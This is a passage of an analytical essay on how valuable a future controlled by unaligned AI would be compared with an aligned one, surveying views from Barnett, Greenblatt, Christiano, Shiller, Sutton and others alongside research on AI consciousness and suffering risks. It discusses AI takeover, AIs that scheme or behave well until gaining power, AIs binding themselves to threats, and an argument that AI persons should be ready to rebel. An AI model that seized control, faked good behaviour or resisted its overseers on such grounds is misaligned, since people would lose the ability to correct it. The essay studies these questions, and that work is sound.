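Barnett replied that happiness matters equally whether or not anyone creates it out of kindness. If an AI gives itself an extremely intense good experience, a utilitarian should value that as much as the same experience in a being the AI created out of kindness. He therefore refused to treat the value of consumption as negligible compared with that of altruism.

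In terms of the example, he is saying that any resources aimed at happiness might earn the 1,000 points per unit, including those that AIs spend on themselves. If AIs aimed 10 units at happiness and used 90 for everything else, they would produce 10,090 points. If people aimed only 1 unit at happiness, r would be about 9.

This is plainly correct as a point about utilitarianism, and Greenblatt's answer was mostly about facts. Selfish people want things for themselves, and he thinks selfish spending by only about ten billion people would be a radically inefficient way to produce well-being. Anyone who wants to turn a galaxy's worth of computing power into happiness has to want many more minds to exist, and Greenblatt presumes this wish would usually be altruistic. He also thinks current training methods are more likely to produce AIs that want certain outcomes than AIs that want certain experiences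 for themselves.

Selfishness could make the AI future very good only if the AIs want to feel good and either there are a great many of them or each can turn enormous resources into its own happiness. Nobody has shown that this is likely. Greenblatt assumes that human and AI selfishness affect the two futures about equally and so cancel out, but that may not be true either.

Greenblatt's and Barnett's overall judgments were closer than this argument suggests. In a 2023 exchange, Greenblatt guessed that unaligned AIs that took over would achieve 10% to 30% of the value of human control. Barnett, who said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers, put unaligned AI built soon at 15% of the value of aligned AI built soon. But he was including his concern for people alive today and for present communities, so his 15% isn't an estimate of r for a total utilitarian.

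### What researchers know about AI consciousness

Most of Barnett's case depends on AIs being able to feel. Researchers in this area use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience. Experts think that machine consciousness is probably possible. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 specialists about computer systems with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them. The median estimates for their creation were 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

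A broader survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues found similar expectations among 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) gives their median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 as 25% to 30%. For 2050, the median estimate was 50% in both groups.

Caviola and Saad also asked whether people would create digital minds on purpose, which matters to the dispute between Barnett and Greenblatt. They asked respondents to imagine the world ten years after the first digital mind, assuming that it was a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median answer was that people would have created 37% of digital minds intentionally, but respondents were deeply split, with one large group saying almost none and another saying almost all. Most respondents expected the minds' overall welfare to be neutral or positive, while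 20% expected it to be negative. If the 20% are right, a larger population of minds created as by-products would make the future worse.

Evidence about existing systems is much harder to interpret. One approach is to list the properties that each leading scientific theory of consciousness requires and check which ones an AI has. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a 2026 survey of the field, reports that Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived fourteen such properties. They concluded in 2023, and again in 2026, that no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness, but that developers could probably use current techniques to build one with many of these properties.

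Barnett had named global workspace theory as one on which sophisticated AIs would quite likely be conscious. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a similar arrangement in a language model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the concepts that the model was disposed to put into words, and argued that these form a workspace. When they disabled it while the model was writing vivid first-person descriptions of experience, the writing became flat and mechanical.

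The same thing happened when the model described another character's experience, so the result may concern language about experience in general. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the model has *access consciousness*, meaning that it can reason with information and report it. They take no position on whether the model feels anything. Reviewers at Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare, agreed that the finding is some evidence for access consciousness but were more cautious about calling the structure a global workspace. Barnett's prediction about the machinery has held up fairly well, but a hedonistic utilitarian would value that machinery only if it also produced feelings.

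Such a utilitarian also needs to know whether the feelings are good or bad. Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov trained language models with rewards and punishments in a meaningless maze and looked for internal changes. According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, they found a single internal direction that tracks how well things are going for the model, even in models that had been through only the initial training on text. Pushing a model one way along this direction made it gloomier and less confident in unrelated tasks, and pushing it the other way reversed the effects. This counts somewhat against Shah's suggestion that AIs may have no equivalent of pleasure and pain. It isn't evidence that the models feel anything, because a network can represent that things are going badly without feeling bad about it.

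Models' statements about their own experience are even less help. Cameron Berg and colleagues asked an open model to attend to its own processing while they adjusted internal features linked to deception. Claims of having experiences appeared in 96% of its responses when those features were suppressed and in 16% when they were amplified. This could mean that the model's usual denials are dishonest. Or the model may have learned to imitate humans' claims to be conscious, and later training then hid this habit.

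### From evidence to probabilities

Two recent projects have tried to combine evidence of this kind into a probability that a system is conscious. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) used 13 perspectives on consciousness and 206 observable indicators to assess language models from 2024, chickens, humans and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They started each at a probability of one in six. The evidence lowered this to 8% for the language models and 0.6% for ELIZA, and raised it to about 50% for chickens and 85% for humans.

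Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that the language models had an 8% chance of being conscious, because they chose the starting probability for illustration. They put more trust in the *likelihood ratio*, which was 0.43, meaning that the evidence was a little under half as likely if the models were conscious as if they weren't. Starting odds of 1 to 5 therefore become 0.43 to 5, which is a probability of about 8%. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 30%, and someone who started at 90% would end at about 79%. The result depends more on the starting probability than on the evidence, which concerns models that are now two years old.

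In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) reached an even wider range for current language models, from below 1% to about 80%. They sort theories by what consciousness depends on, such as a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure or the workings of a living organism. Much of the range comes from how much weight you give each of these, and they stress that it shows how sensitive the results are to assumptions and isn't a measurement.

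The report by Chandaria and colleagues also gives Barnett some support. They find that the properties linked to consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence requires, so more capable AIs may also be stronger candidates for consciousness. They describe this part as speculative and highly contested. In any case, an AI able to run a civilisation would be very different from a 2024 chatbot, so a low probability that the chatbot is conscious needn't apply to that AI.

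### How much the probability of consciousness changes r

Even for a hedonist, r can be higher than 0.3 if the AIs in charge have a 30% chance of being conscious, because an aligned future would also depend heavily on AI. If AIs can't feel, that future may also lose most of its value.

Call the chance that the AIs are conscious p. Suppose Barnett is right that value comes mainly as a by-product and that both futures would be equally good if AIs can feel, with a value of 1. If they can't, the unaligned future is worth 0, and the aligned one is worth whatever people achieve without conscious AI, which we can call h. Averaging over the two cases gives

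r = p / (p + (1 − p)h)

The table shows two versions of this. In one, people without conscious AI achieve only a hundredth as much, so h = 0.01. In the other, they do just as well by other means, so h = 1 and r = p. The last column uses Greenblatt's assumptions and the numbers from the earlier example, including the 100-fold gap in what counts as a good experience. It also assumes that people would find some way to make conscious minds whatever happens, and that unconscious AIs would make none.

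| Chance that the AIs are conscious | r if value is a by-product and people need conscious AI | r if value is a by-product and people don't need it | r if most value is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The second column stays high because there is little to lose in the cases where AIs can't feel. I wouldn't rely heavily on that column, because people who kept control could study consciousness for centuries and then choose machines that have it. Caviola and Saad's respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to support experience in principle, though they expected machine-learning systems to come first. If people built such simulations and cared enough to run them in large numbers, h would be closer to 1.

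Barnett also answered the objection that AIs are only 70% likely to be conscious while humans certainly are. AI minds might hold more well-being for the same energy or matter, and if they held 1.5 times as much, the expected value would be 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times the human one. But people in an aligned future could run those efficient minds too. And as Shah noted, how much well-being AIs could hold for a given amount of energy or matter doesn't show whether they would want to create it.

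On Greenblatt's assumptions, this last question matters far more than consciousness does. Raising p from 10% to 90% increases r by only about 0.08. With p at 90%, r rises from 0.09 to about 0.91 if the AIs share your idea of a good life, because the 100-fold gap disappears.

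## The view that it depends on which AI takes our place

If r can be 0.09 for one unaligned AI and 0.91 for another, the average matters less than which AI we would get. Paul Christiano took this approach in a 2018 essay on when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He saw two reasons to be glad if AIs spread through the universe and achieved their goals. They might be aligned, so that their success was also ours, or they might flourish on their own terms in a way we could be happy about. Christiano worked mostly on the first but thought the second was a plausible plan B.

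He considers an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. A good successor therefore needs an r above 0.9. An AI with an r of 0.5 would fail this test, even though it would be far better than extinction.

Christiano guessed that AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value we lose by building unaligned AI. This gives an r of about 0.25 if the future would otherwise be worth no more than extinction. He said that further thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. If one possible AI in four were as good as an aligned one and the rest were worthless, someone who could tell them apart and choose which to build would raise r from 0.25 to 1 without solving alignment. Christiano's best guess was that the most important question in moral philosophy at the time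 was which AIs are good successors, partly because so few people had worked on it.

### Caring about an AI and giving it what it wants

An AI might be able to suffer, in which case we should not mistreat it. It might also have preferences that we should be glad to see satisfied. Christiano thinks people easily confuse these two properties. An AI that felt miserable without paperclips would deserve some concern, but that would not justify letting it turn the galaxy into paperclips. He thinks the AI's preferences matter far more for the long-run future than its own experience, because they determine what happens to everything else.

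Christiano also doubted that good experiences would arise by luck, because if an AI wants some object to exist and the object happens to be conscious, nobody is trying to make that object's life go well. In the argument with Barnett, Greenblatt likewise expected little value from minds that the economy creates as a by-product.

People who expect to be happy for AI whatever it does often think of it as a child, but Christiano thought a corporation was just as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo could spread through space maximising some strange goal descended from profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything. Developers might also make such a system better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who objected to giving it power would seem monstrous. Christiano accepted that the opposite mistake, cruelty to AIs that deserve our sympathy, is also a real risk.

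### The golden rule and the simulated civilisation

Christiano's case that some unaligned AIs would be good successors begins with the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him, largely because he would want their help if their positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. An unaligned AI may be in a similar position, since we have power over it only because we got here first. If refusing to build one meant a serious risk of extinction, a good citizen of the cosmos might prefer to hand control to it. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we do. Real AIs almost certainly don't come from that range, so he imagined one that nearly does.

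Suppose we simulate the Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation. When its people are slightly less advanced than we are, we show them the real world and give them control of it. These simulated people are the "AI" that takes our place. They run on computers, perhaps 1,000 times faster than we do, and ecological collapse can't hurt them. They would also find alignment easier than we do, because any AI they built would not think much faster than they do.

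If every civilisation handed its world to a civilisation it had simulated, each would lose its own world and receive another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks this shuffle would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction. The obvious problem is that some civilisations could cheat by keeping their own worlds. Suppose half of all civilisations are nice and hand over to a random simulated one, while the other half are mean and keep their worlds. Half of the nice civilisations' worlds then go to mean ones, which end up with 75% of all worlds.

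Nice civilisations should therefore hand over only to others that would do the same. If one candidate in ten passes, the search takes about ten attempts. Christiano suggests saving effort by simulating only individuals and groups who face the important decisions, perhaps never more than 100,000 people at once. The simulated people would have to believe they had evolved naturally, or they might behave well just to pass.

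Even a selfish civilisation has some reason to cooperate, because it might be the one being tested. Suppose that, outside a simulation, it values handing over to strangers at 0.5 and taking its chances with AI at 0.9. Inside a simulation, refusing gets it nothing, while agreeing gets it the real world, worth 1. If the probability of being inside is p, agreeing is worth 0.5(1 − p) + p and refusing is worth 0.9(1 − p), so agreeing is better when p is above about 29%. If the civilisation places no value on what strangers do, that threshold rises to about 47%. These numbers are invented, and the argument fails if an unkind civilisation can pass the test by pretending to be kind.

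A commenter on the essay thought that choosing the right candidates might be as hard as alignment. You need to know whether the simulated aliens would test their own candidates properly, because handing over to someone who accepts anybody is no better than picking at random. You can't find out by simulating their test in full, because each simulated world has less computing power than the one running it, so control could pass only to smaller and smaller civilisations. You would have to predict the aliens' politics from a partial simulation. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could also study the aliens in a huge range of situations, fake the results of their experiments and recruit some of them to explain the others.

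He called the scheme completely insane and hideously intractable, and meant it only to show that at least one kind of unaligned AI would be a good successor. The argument is fairly convincing for anyone who shares Christiano's feelings about aliens. He also said that if there are any good successors, there are probably many, because he had a weak intuition that a civilisation's moral worth doesn't depend on small details, such as whether its planets are 10% smaller than ours. This second claim is much harder to support. A system trained on human writing and then rewarded for useful work differs from an evolved society in much more than small details, and whether such training produces good values is a separate question.

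### When the benefit is somewhere else

Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, pointed out that the essay contained two ideas of a good successor. A *directly good* successor does things with our part of the universe that are good by our values. An *indirectly good* successor may not, but handing control to it is still good because doing so is correlated with someone far away handing control to an AI that shares our values.

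This differs from an ordinary trade because distant civilisations don't see what we do. The idea is that they face the same choice and reason about it much as we do. If careful reasoning leads us to hand over our world, it probably leads them to do the same, and some of them will be handing theirs to minds like ours. This reasoning follows *updateless decision theory*, in which you choose the policy you would have wanted before you knew which civilisation you were in.

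Dai worried about counting the same intuition twice. Someone could end up too generous if a single feeling about fairness led them both to care about aliens for their own sake and to adopt a decision theory that recommends kindness to aliens. Christiano agreed that if decision theory turned out to explain the golden rule, the rule would be weaker evidence about what we value. He leaned slightly towards thinking that indirectly good successors matter more, though he called the distinction muddled.

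Direct goodness matters much more for the value of a takeover. The indirect benefit depends on our choosing to hand over power, and we make no such choice when an AI seizes it. If that AI does nothing good with our galaxies, it is hard to see what we would get in return elsewhere.

### Is a good successor just an aligned AI?

Another commenter objected that the essay answered its own question. Like Yudkowsky, the commenter held that any AI future we would welcome must share our values at some level. The commenter argued that we would trust the simulated civilisation because we expected its values to be somewhat like ours, so the supposedly unaligned AI we valued would in fact be aligned.

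But the simulated people aren't trying to do what we want, so under Christiano's definition they are unaligned, even if we like them. When another reader pointed this out, the objector replied that an AI's moral worth depends on what it does, regardless of what it is trying to do.

That seems right, but the two categories still differ. A good successor has to have good aims, whereas an aligned AI has to take its direction from someone else, whose aims may be good or bad. The objection does show that looking for a good successor doesn't avoid questions about human values, since somebody has to judge which foreign values are good enough. One reader suggested asking whether you could imagine wanting what the AI wants if you changed only inessential facts about yourself. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which facts are essential, and the reader admitted to having no good account of that.

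### People who welcome AI as an heir

Some writers are much more enthusiastic about being replaced. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards, put his case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. Sutton thinks that succession is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can settle how the whole world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
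3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. They lead to rule by AI or by AI-augmented people, and Sutton agreed that the results could be good or bad. He had separate reasons for optimism. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building intelligence would be a triumph of that effort and begin a new stage of the universe. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. Sutton says we can choose whether to be proud of them as our offspring or horrified by them as strangers.

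Patel replied that kinship is a poor guide to whether we should welcome our successors. The Nazis were human, and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Someone in tsarist Russia who wanted change still had good reason to ask what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Sutton thinks humanity's record is poor and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist on how the whole future should go. But when Patel suggested teaching AIs to be honest and to refuse to do harm, as parents teach children, Sutton mostly agreed and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This condition rules out a takeover against human wishes, so we can learn little about r from Sutton's hopes for succession.

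Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves now if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice also changed which people were later born. Climate change is the usual example. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that there is no good reason to accept this but deny that we should greatly improve future lives when we would have to give up comparatively little. If our actions affect who will exist, we can't make particular future people better or worse off, and can only choose between better-off and worse-off populations.

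Humans age, fall ill, want things they can't have and treat each other cruelly, largely because evolution selected for survival rather than well-being. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds with all our morally relevant capacities and none of these defects. He argues that land, energy and effort would then do more good supporting them than supporting us, so the decent thing would be to let humanity end and leave them the planet. He adds that if a life without obstacles would be shallow, we could give artificial minds obstacles too.

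Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humanity. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. His argument assumes that the designers can choose the new minds' characters. Designers with that much control would have solved most of the alignment problem, so his conclusion doesn't apply to an AI whose aims nobody chose.

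Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to define and build what he calls a "worthy successor". In his interview series, which includes *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, he looks for the kinds of intelligence that deserve to steer the future after us. The journalist Sigal Samuel reported in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* that many attendees at Faggella's September 2025 symposium in New York saw AI as our rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. But Faggella doesn't welcome every successor, and his conversation with Robert Wright (2026) covered succession scenarios to avoid. Others seem to set no conditions. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore describes a group whom the author David A. Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics", who would create AI life whatever the consequences, even if it eliminated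 us.

Samuel told Sean Illing of Vox that this movement borrows old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence, and that AI is a dangerous thing to worship. Those religious ideas may explain the movement's appeal, but they can't show that a particular successor would be bad. The LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* criticizes standards some people use to judge a successor, such as how much entropy or intelligence it produces. One reader agreed, noting that we should distrust a formula that gives its highest score to a uniform cloud of gas. This is a serious problem for anyone who welcomes AI because it would be more intelligent or complex than we are. Christiano and Shiller avoid it because they ask whether the successor's aims or lives would be good.

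### Keeping the choice open

Even if we could build an AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one. With an aligned AI, people can keep thinking about what kinds of life are worth creating, and hand over control later if that turns out to be best. Handing control to an unaligned AI may be irreversible.

The value of this option depends on what people would do with it. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, suppose that people who never handed over to an AI would reach 0.1, and that a candidate AI is equally likely to reach 0 or 1. Handing over at once then has an expected value of 0.5. If people instead wait, learn which kind of AI it is, and hand over only if it is good, the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

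Waiting is only slightly better here. If people would hand over in only half the cases where they knew an AI was good, waiting would be worth 0.325. They would have to hand over in at least 89% of those cases for waiting to beat an immediate handover. But if people could reach 0.8 by themselves, waiting would be better even if they never handed over. It would also be better if the candidate had only a 5% chance of being good, which may be a fairer guess for an untested AI.

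So the case for an early handover is strongest for someone who trusts the AI and has a low opinion of people. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, comes close to this position in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The blogger guesses that continued human control would probably lead to a world that follows no particular moral view, with less than 10% of the value of a world based on a good compromise between moral theories. The blogger also guesses that, if there are moral truths, the compromise world would have less than 10% of the value of one that followed them, which would put human control below 1% of the best outcome.

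Bentham's Bulldog also doesn't expect AI advice to help people enough. Many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, and they would probably also ignore an AI that told them to take wild animals' suffering seriously. Keeping a human veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Important decisions might also come too quickly for people to make them well.

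Still, Bentham's Bulldog is proposing a voluntary handover to aligned systems, and wants strong evidence first that the AIs aren't scheming. They should also have stable preferences, be good at philosophy, be willing to change their minds and have already succeeded at lower-stakes work such as running a company. Governments might require leading AIs from several developers to agree on a plan, so that no company could use the handover to take power. People could keep the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest. This is compatible with Christiano's argument, since people would be using the option to hand over control that alignment had preserved.

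The two disagree more over whether control should stay with people by default. Bentham's Bulldog says it isn't obviously safer for people to hold power that they might later give to AI than for AI to hold power that it might later give back, since people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for a long time. But people probably couldn't take power back from a superintelligence unless it agreed, though they could hand power over without its agreement. The proposed legal process for reclaiming control would therefore work only if the AIs respected it, and people would need good evidence that they would before handing over control.

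That evidence may be hard to get. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs reason better than the best humans. Christiano's worry about systems built to win our sympathy applies here, because an AI could impress philosophers by being persuasive rather than right. A long trial period would help, though a power-seeking AI could behave well until it gained power.

Waiting could also wrong the AIs themselves. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that if AIs were persons, designing them to put our interests first would be like creating a race of slaves, even if they enjoyed serving, and that a self-respecting person should be ready to rebel against severe oppression. If Schwitzgebel is right, it would be seriously wrong to rely on happy, obedient AI persons to keep our options open for centuries.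 We might avoid the problem by using AIs that aren't persons, if we can tell which ones are. We could also give AI persons rights, but Bentham's Bulldog expects that if they could vote, they would eventually make nearly all the decisions because there would be so many of them.

A successful voluntary handover would lower r by making the aligned future better. In the earlier example, a takeover achieves 0.05 of the best feasible future and people in control achieve 0.1, so r is 0.5. If those people eventually handed over to a successor that achieved 1, r would be 0.05, even though the takeover would be no worse.

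## The view that it could be worse than extinction

An unaligned AI could fill the universe with minds that suffer, or take it from others who would have used it well. Either could make the future worse than extinction (r below 0), even if the AI isn't cruel.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a *suffering risk*, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. Space is so large that even rare suffering could reach that scale. They cite estimates that one star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a trillion of those minds were in agony, there would be ten trillion minds in agony around a single star, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

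Suffering on this scale doesn't always make r negative. Sotala and Gloor use a simple score in which a mostly happy life counts as +1 and a mostly unhappy one as −1. A future with an astronomical number of tormented minds could still have a high total if happy minds greatly outnumbered them. Unhappy lives could even be in the majority for a while, if enough happy ones came later. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, might consider both futures better than an empty universe. They would prefer the empty universe only if unhappy lives outweighed happy ones over all time.

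### Suffering as a by-product

Animals seem to have evolved pain because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence might build its worker robots and software agents to feel pain for the same reason. People refrain from harming others partly out of empathy, which evolved under conditions that wouldn't apply to an AI ruling alone.

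The workers might also have little happiness to offset their pain. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills, friendships and other resources. If she is right, an AI running a command economy could have a use for fear and pain, since it would want workers to avoid damage, but very little use for joy, since it might not want them to accumulate resources of their own.

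An AI's research could cause suffering too. It might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in different situations to study their psychology, and then delete them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". An AI might also simulate the evolution of life many times to estimate how common alien civilisations are, and the simulated animals could suffer as real ones did.

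It is unclear how much of the universe an unaligned AI would use for any of this. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik, who cares mainly about reducing suffering, considers what a paperclip maximiser would need once its factories were running. The best factory might follow a fixed routine, with simple machines that never go hungry, fight or meet predators. A few intelligent agents would supervise them, and perhaps a few planets' worth of computers would do science and plan for alien invasions. In that case, most of the AI's matter would do mechanical work that nobody experiences.

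Detailed simulations would also take a lot of computing power. Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate the planet's exact physics, so an AI would have to simplify most of what it simulated. But it might keep the detail in the parts that interested it most, such as animals' brains.

We also don't know how simple a system can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, most of the AI's workers may feel nothing. Soares thinks very few unaligned superintelligences would be conscious, and if their workers weren't conscious either, r would be close to 0 rather than negative. Doubts about machine consciousness therefore make both very bad and very good AI futures less likely.

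Sotala and Gloor discuss the most hopeful argument, which comes from Carl Shulman. A civilisation might use some of its resources to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If both take the same amount of energy to produce, a civilisation with even a weak preference for happiness could create enough of it to outweigh all the suffering that arises by accident. Sotala and Gloor point out that this argument fails if an AI without compassion controls everything and creates no such happiness. Shulman's argument is therefore much more reassuring about an aligned future than about an AI takeover.

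In the earlier example with 100 units of resources, each ordinary unit produced 1 point of well-being as a by-product, and people used one unit to make 1,000 points on purpose. If each ordinary unit produces 1 point of suffering instead, the AI future is worth −100 and the aligned future is worth 1,000 − 99 = 901, so r is about −0.11. It is only slightly negative because people's deliberate efforts make the aligned future so good. It would take far more suffering to make r strongly negative.

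### Threats between AIs

Deliberate cruelty could produce more suffering per unit of resources than carelessness. Taylor writes in *Measurement Research Agenda* that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that studies how to reduce s-risks, worries mainly about suffering that advanced AIs create on purpose when in conflict with each other.

For example, one AI might want more resources while another cares about preventing suffering. The first can threaten to create enormous numbers of tormented minds unless the second gives way. If the threat works, nobody has to suffer. But if the second AI refuses when the first has already bound itself to carry out the threat, the first will create those minds.

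Advanced AIs might be very good at making commitments they can't reverse. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each build a successor that will insist on 60% of some resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both might build such a successor before learning that the other has too. The successors would then demand 120% of the resource between them and be unable to back down, even though neither original AI wanted a fight.

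The agenda proposes ways to make such failures less harmful. An AI could give its successor a *surrogate goal*, a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than its original one, such as protecting a worthless object. Anyone who wanted to threaten the successor would then threaten the object. The successor would concede as much as before, but if the bargaining failed, only the object would be lost. Two AIs could also agree to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting one.

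These methods don't require the AIs to agree on a fair division, and the Center expects advanced AIs will probably use them. But an early decision could rule them out. For instance, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal.

A threat to create suffering works only against an agent that cares about suffering, so such threats would be useless in a universe where every powerful AI was indifferent to it. The risk is greater when an unaligned AI has to bargain with an aligned one, with compassionate aliens, or with an AI that picked up some human concern for others. A world in which aligned and unaligned AIs share power could therefore contain more suffering than one controlled by a single indifferent AI. A civilization with aligned AI would face the same danger if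 it met hostile aliens. Sotala and Gloor see a similar problem with giving AIs a backup goal of reducing suffering in case alignment fails, because rivals could then create suffering to control them.

An AI could also want others to suffer for no strategic reason. The Center's other main research agenda is about how spite, sadism and a desire to punish emerge in language models. An AI with these traits might carry out threats that a purely calculating one would drop, or hurt others when it had nothing to gain.

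### Almost getting it right

An AI that nearly shares human values could cause more suffering than one that maximises paperclips. Tomasik gives the example of designers who want an AI to create huge numbers of simulated human lives. To save computing power, the AI leaves out some detail, and the people it creates have mental disorders or go mad in surroundings that don't suit them. A paperclip maximiser would almost never do this, since its goal doesn't involve making people. A fully controlled AI probably wouldn't do it for long, because its owners would notice and fix the problem. The risk is highest when an AI has learned to value something like human life and people can no longer correct it.

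Sotala and Gloor also suggest that an AI could learn what people have valued but give too much weight to the wrong values. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it might cause improper sexual dreams, and they thought preventing these mattered more than relieving the mother's pain. An AI that prioritised values like these could preserve a great deal of suffering for reasons most people now find absurd.

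A sign error could also lead to a future worse than extinction. An AI that contains a complete description of what people value would need only a small change to pursue the opposite. Yudkowsky has therefore proposed building AIs that never contain enough information to work out which futures people would find worse than death.

This complicates the argument that learning from human data makes an AI's future better. Barnett and Shah both treat closeness to human values as a reason for a higher r, and on average it may be. But closeness also makes the worst outcomes more likely, so r could fall before it rises as AIs become more humanlike. Nobody has a good estimate of how often near misses are hellish rather than disappointing, which determines how far r would fall.

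### Would people cause less suffering?

People could also fill the universe with suffering if they stayed in control. They already slaughter tens of billions of land animals a year for food. Sotala and Gloor point out that if an aligned AI gave everyone a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happened there, some owners would almost certainly use it for cruelty. Competition could cause suffering even if nobody was cruel. If anxious minds turned out to be more productive than happy ones, employers who insisted on happy workers might go out of business.

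Sotala and Gloor also give a more hopeful view, from Ben West, that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they produce meat cheaply, so people might abandon them once growing meat from cells was cheaper. Lazy people could still let a lot of suffering happen, for example by filling video games with conscious characters for players to kill. But an aligned superintelligence powerful enough to keep the peace could prevent suffering that nobody wants, if people asked it to.

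Tomasik tried to compare the two futures by adding up the suffering in each. All the numbers are made up and the units are arbitrary. Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive ones for suffering prevented.

| Source | Rogue AI | AI inspired by human values |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and other parts of the AI that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
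| Strange, extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Finding ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild nature, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

People would cause less suffering through experiments than an unaligned AI because they have some empathy, but more suffering overall because they want many more conscious minds to exist. A paperclip needs no further work once the AI has made it, but a civilisation that values experience has to keep running minds, and some of those minds may have terrible lives even if most are happy.

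The totals are so close that small changes would reverse the order. If people discovered ways to prevent 70 units of suffering instead of 50, their future would contain less suffering than the AI's. A rogue AI that wanted to minimise something, such as cancer, might also try to shrink the universe, and Tomasik would then change its −100 to perhaps +50, for a total of −60. He says his estimates have huge error bars, so they give no good reason to think either future contains more suffering. Someone who wants to minimise suffering therefore can't assume that aligning AI will help.

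But Tomasik's list leaves out happiness. Even if the two futures contain equal suffering, most people would prefer the one with far more happiness, and this difference in happiness can determine whether r is positive or negative.

### How the weight on suffering changes the sign

Suppose the aligned future contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and the unaligned future contains 10 of happiness and 5 of suffering. One person might weigh a unit of suffering the same as a unit of happiness, and another several times as heavily. The table multiplies each future's suffering by this weight and subtracts the result from its happiness.

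| Weight on suffering | Aligned future | Unaligned future | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | −10 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 50 | −40 | −0.80 |
| 30 | −50 | −140 | Not meaningful |

So r can turn negative even if AI causes no more suffering than people would, because the unaligned future has less happiness to make up for it. At a weight of 10, someone would choose extinction over a takeover but would still much prefer an aligned future to either.

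Above a weight of 20, the aligned future is also worse than extinction, so the scale no longer works. The formula gives r = 2.8 for the last row, which means that the unaligned future is 2.8 times as far below extinction as the aligned one, not that it is better.

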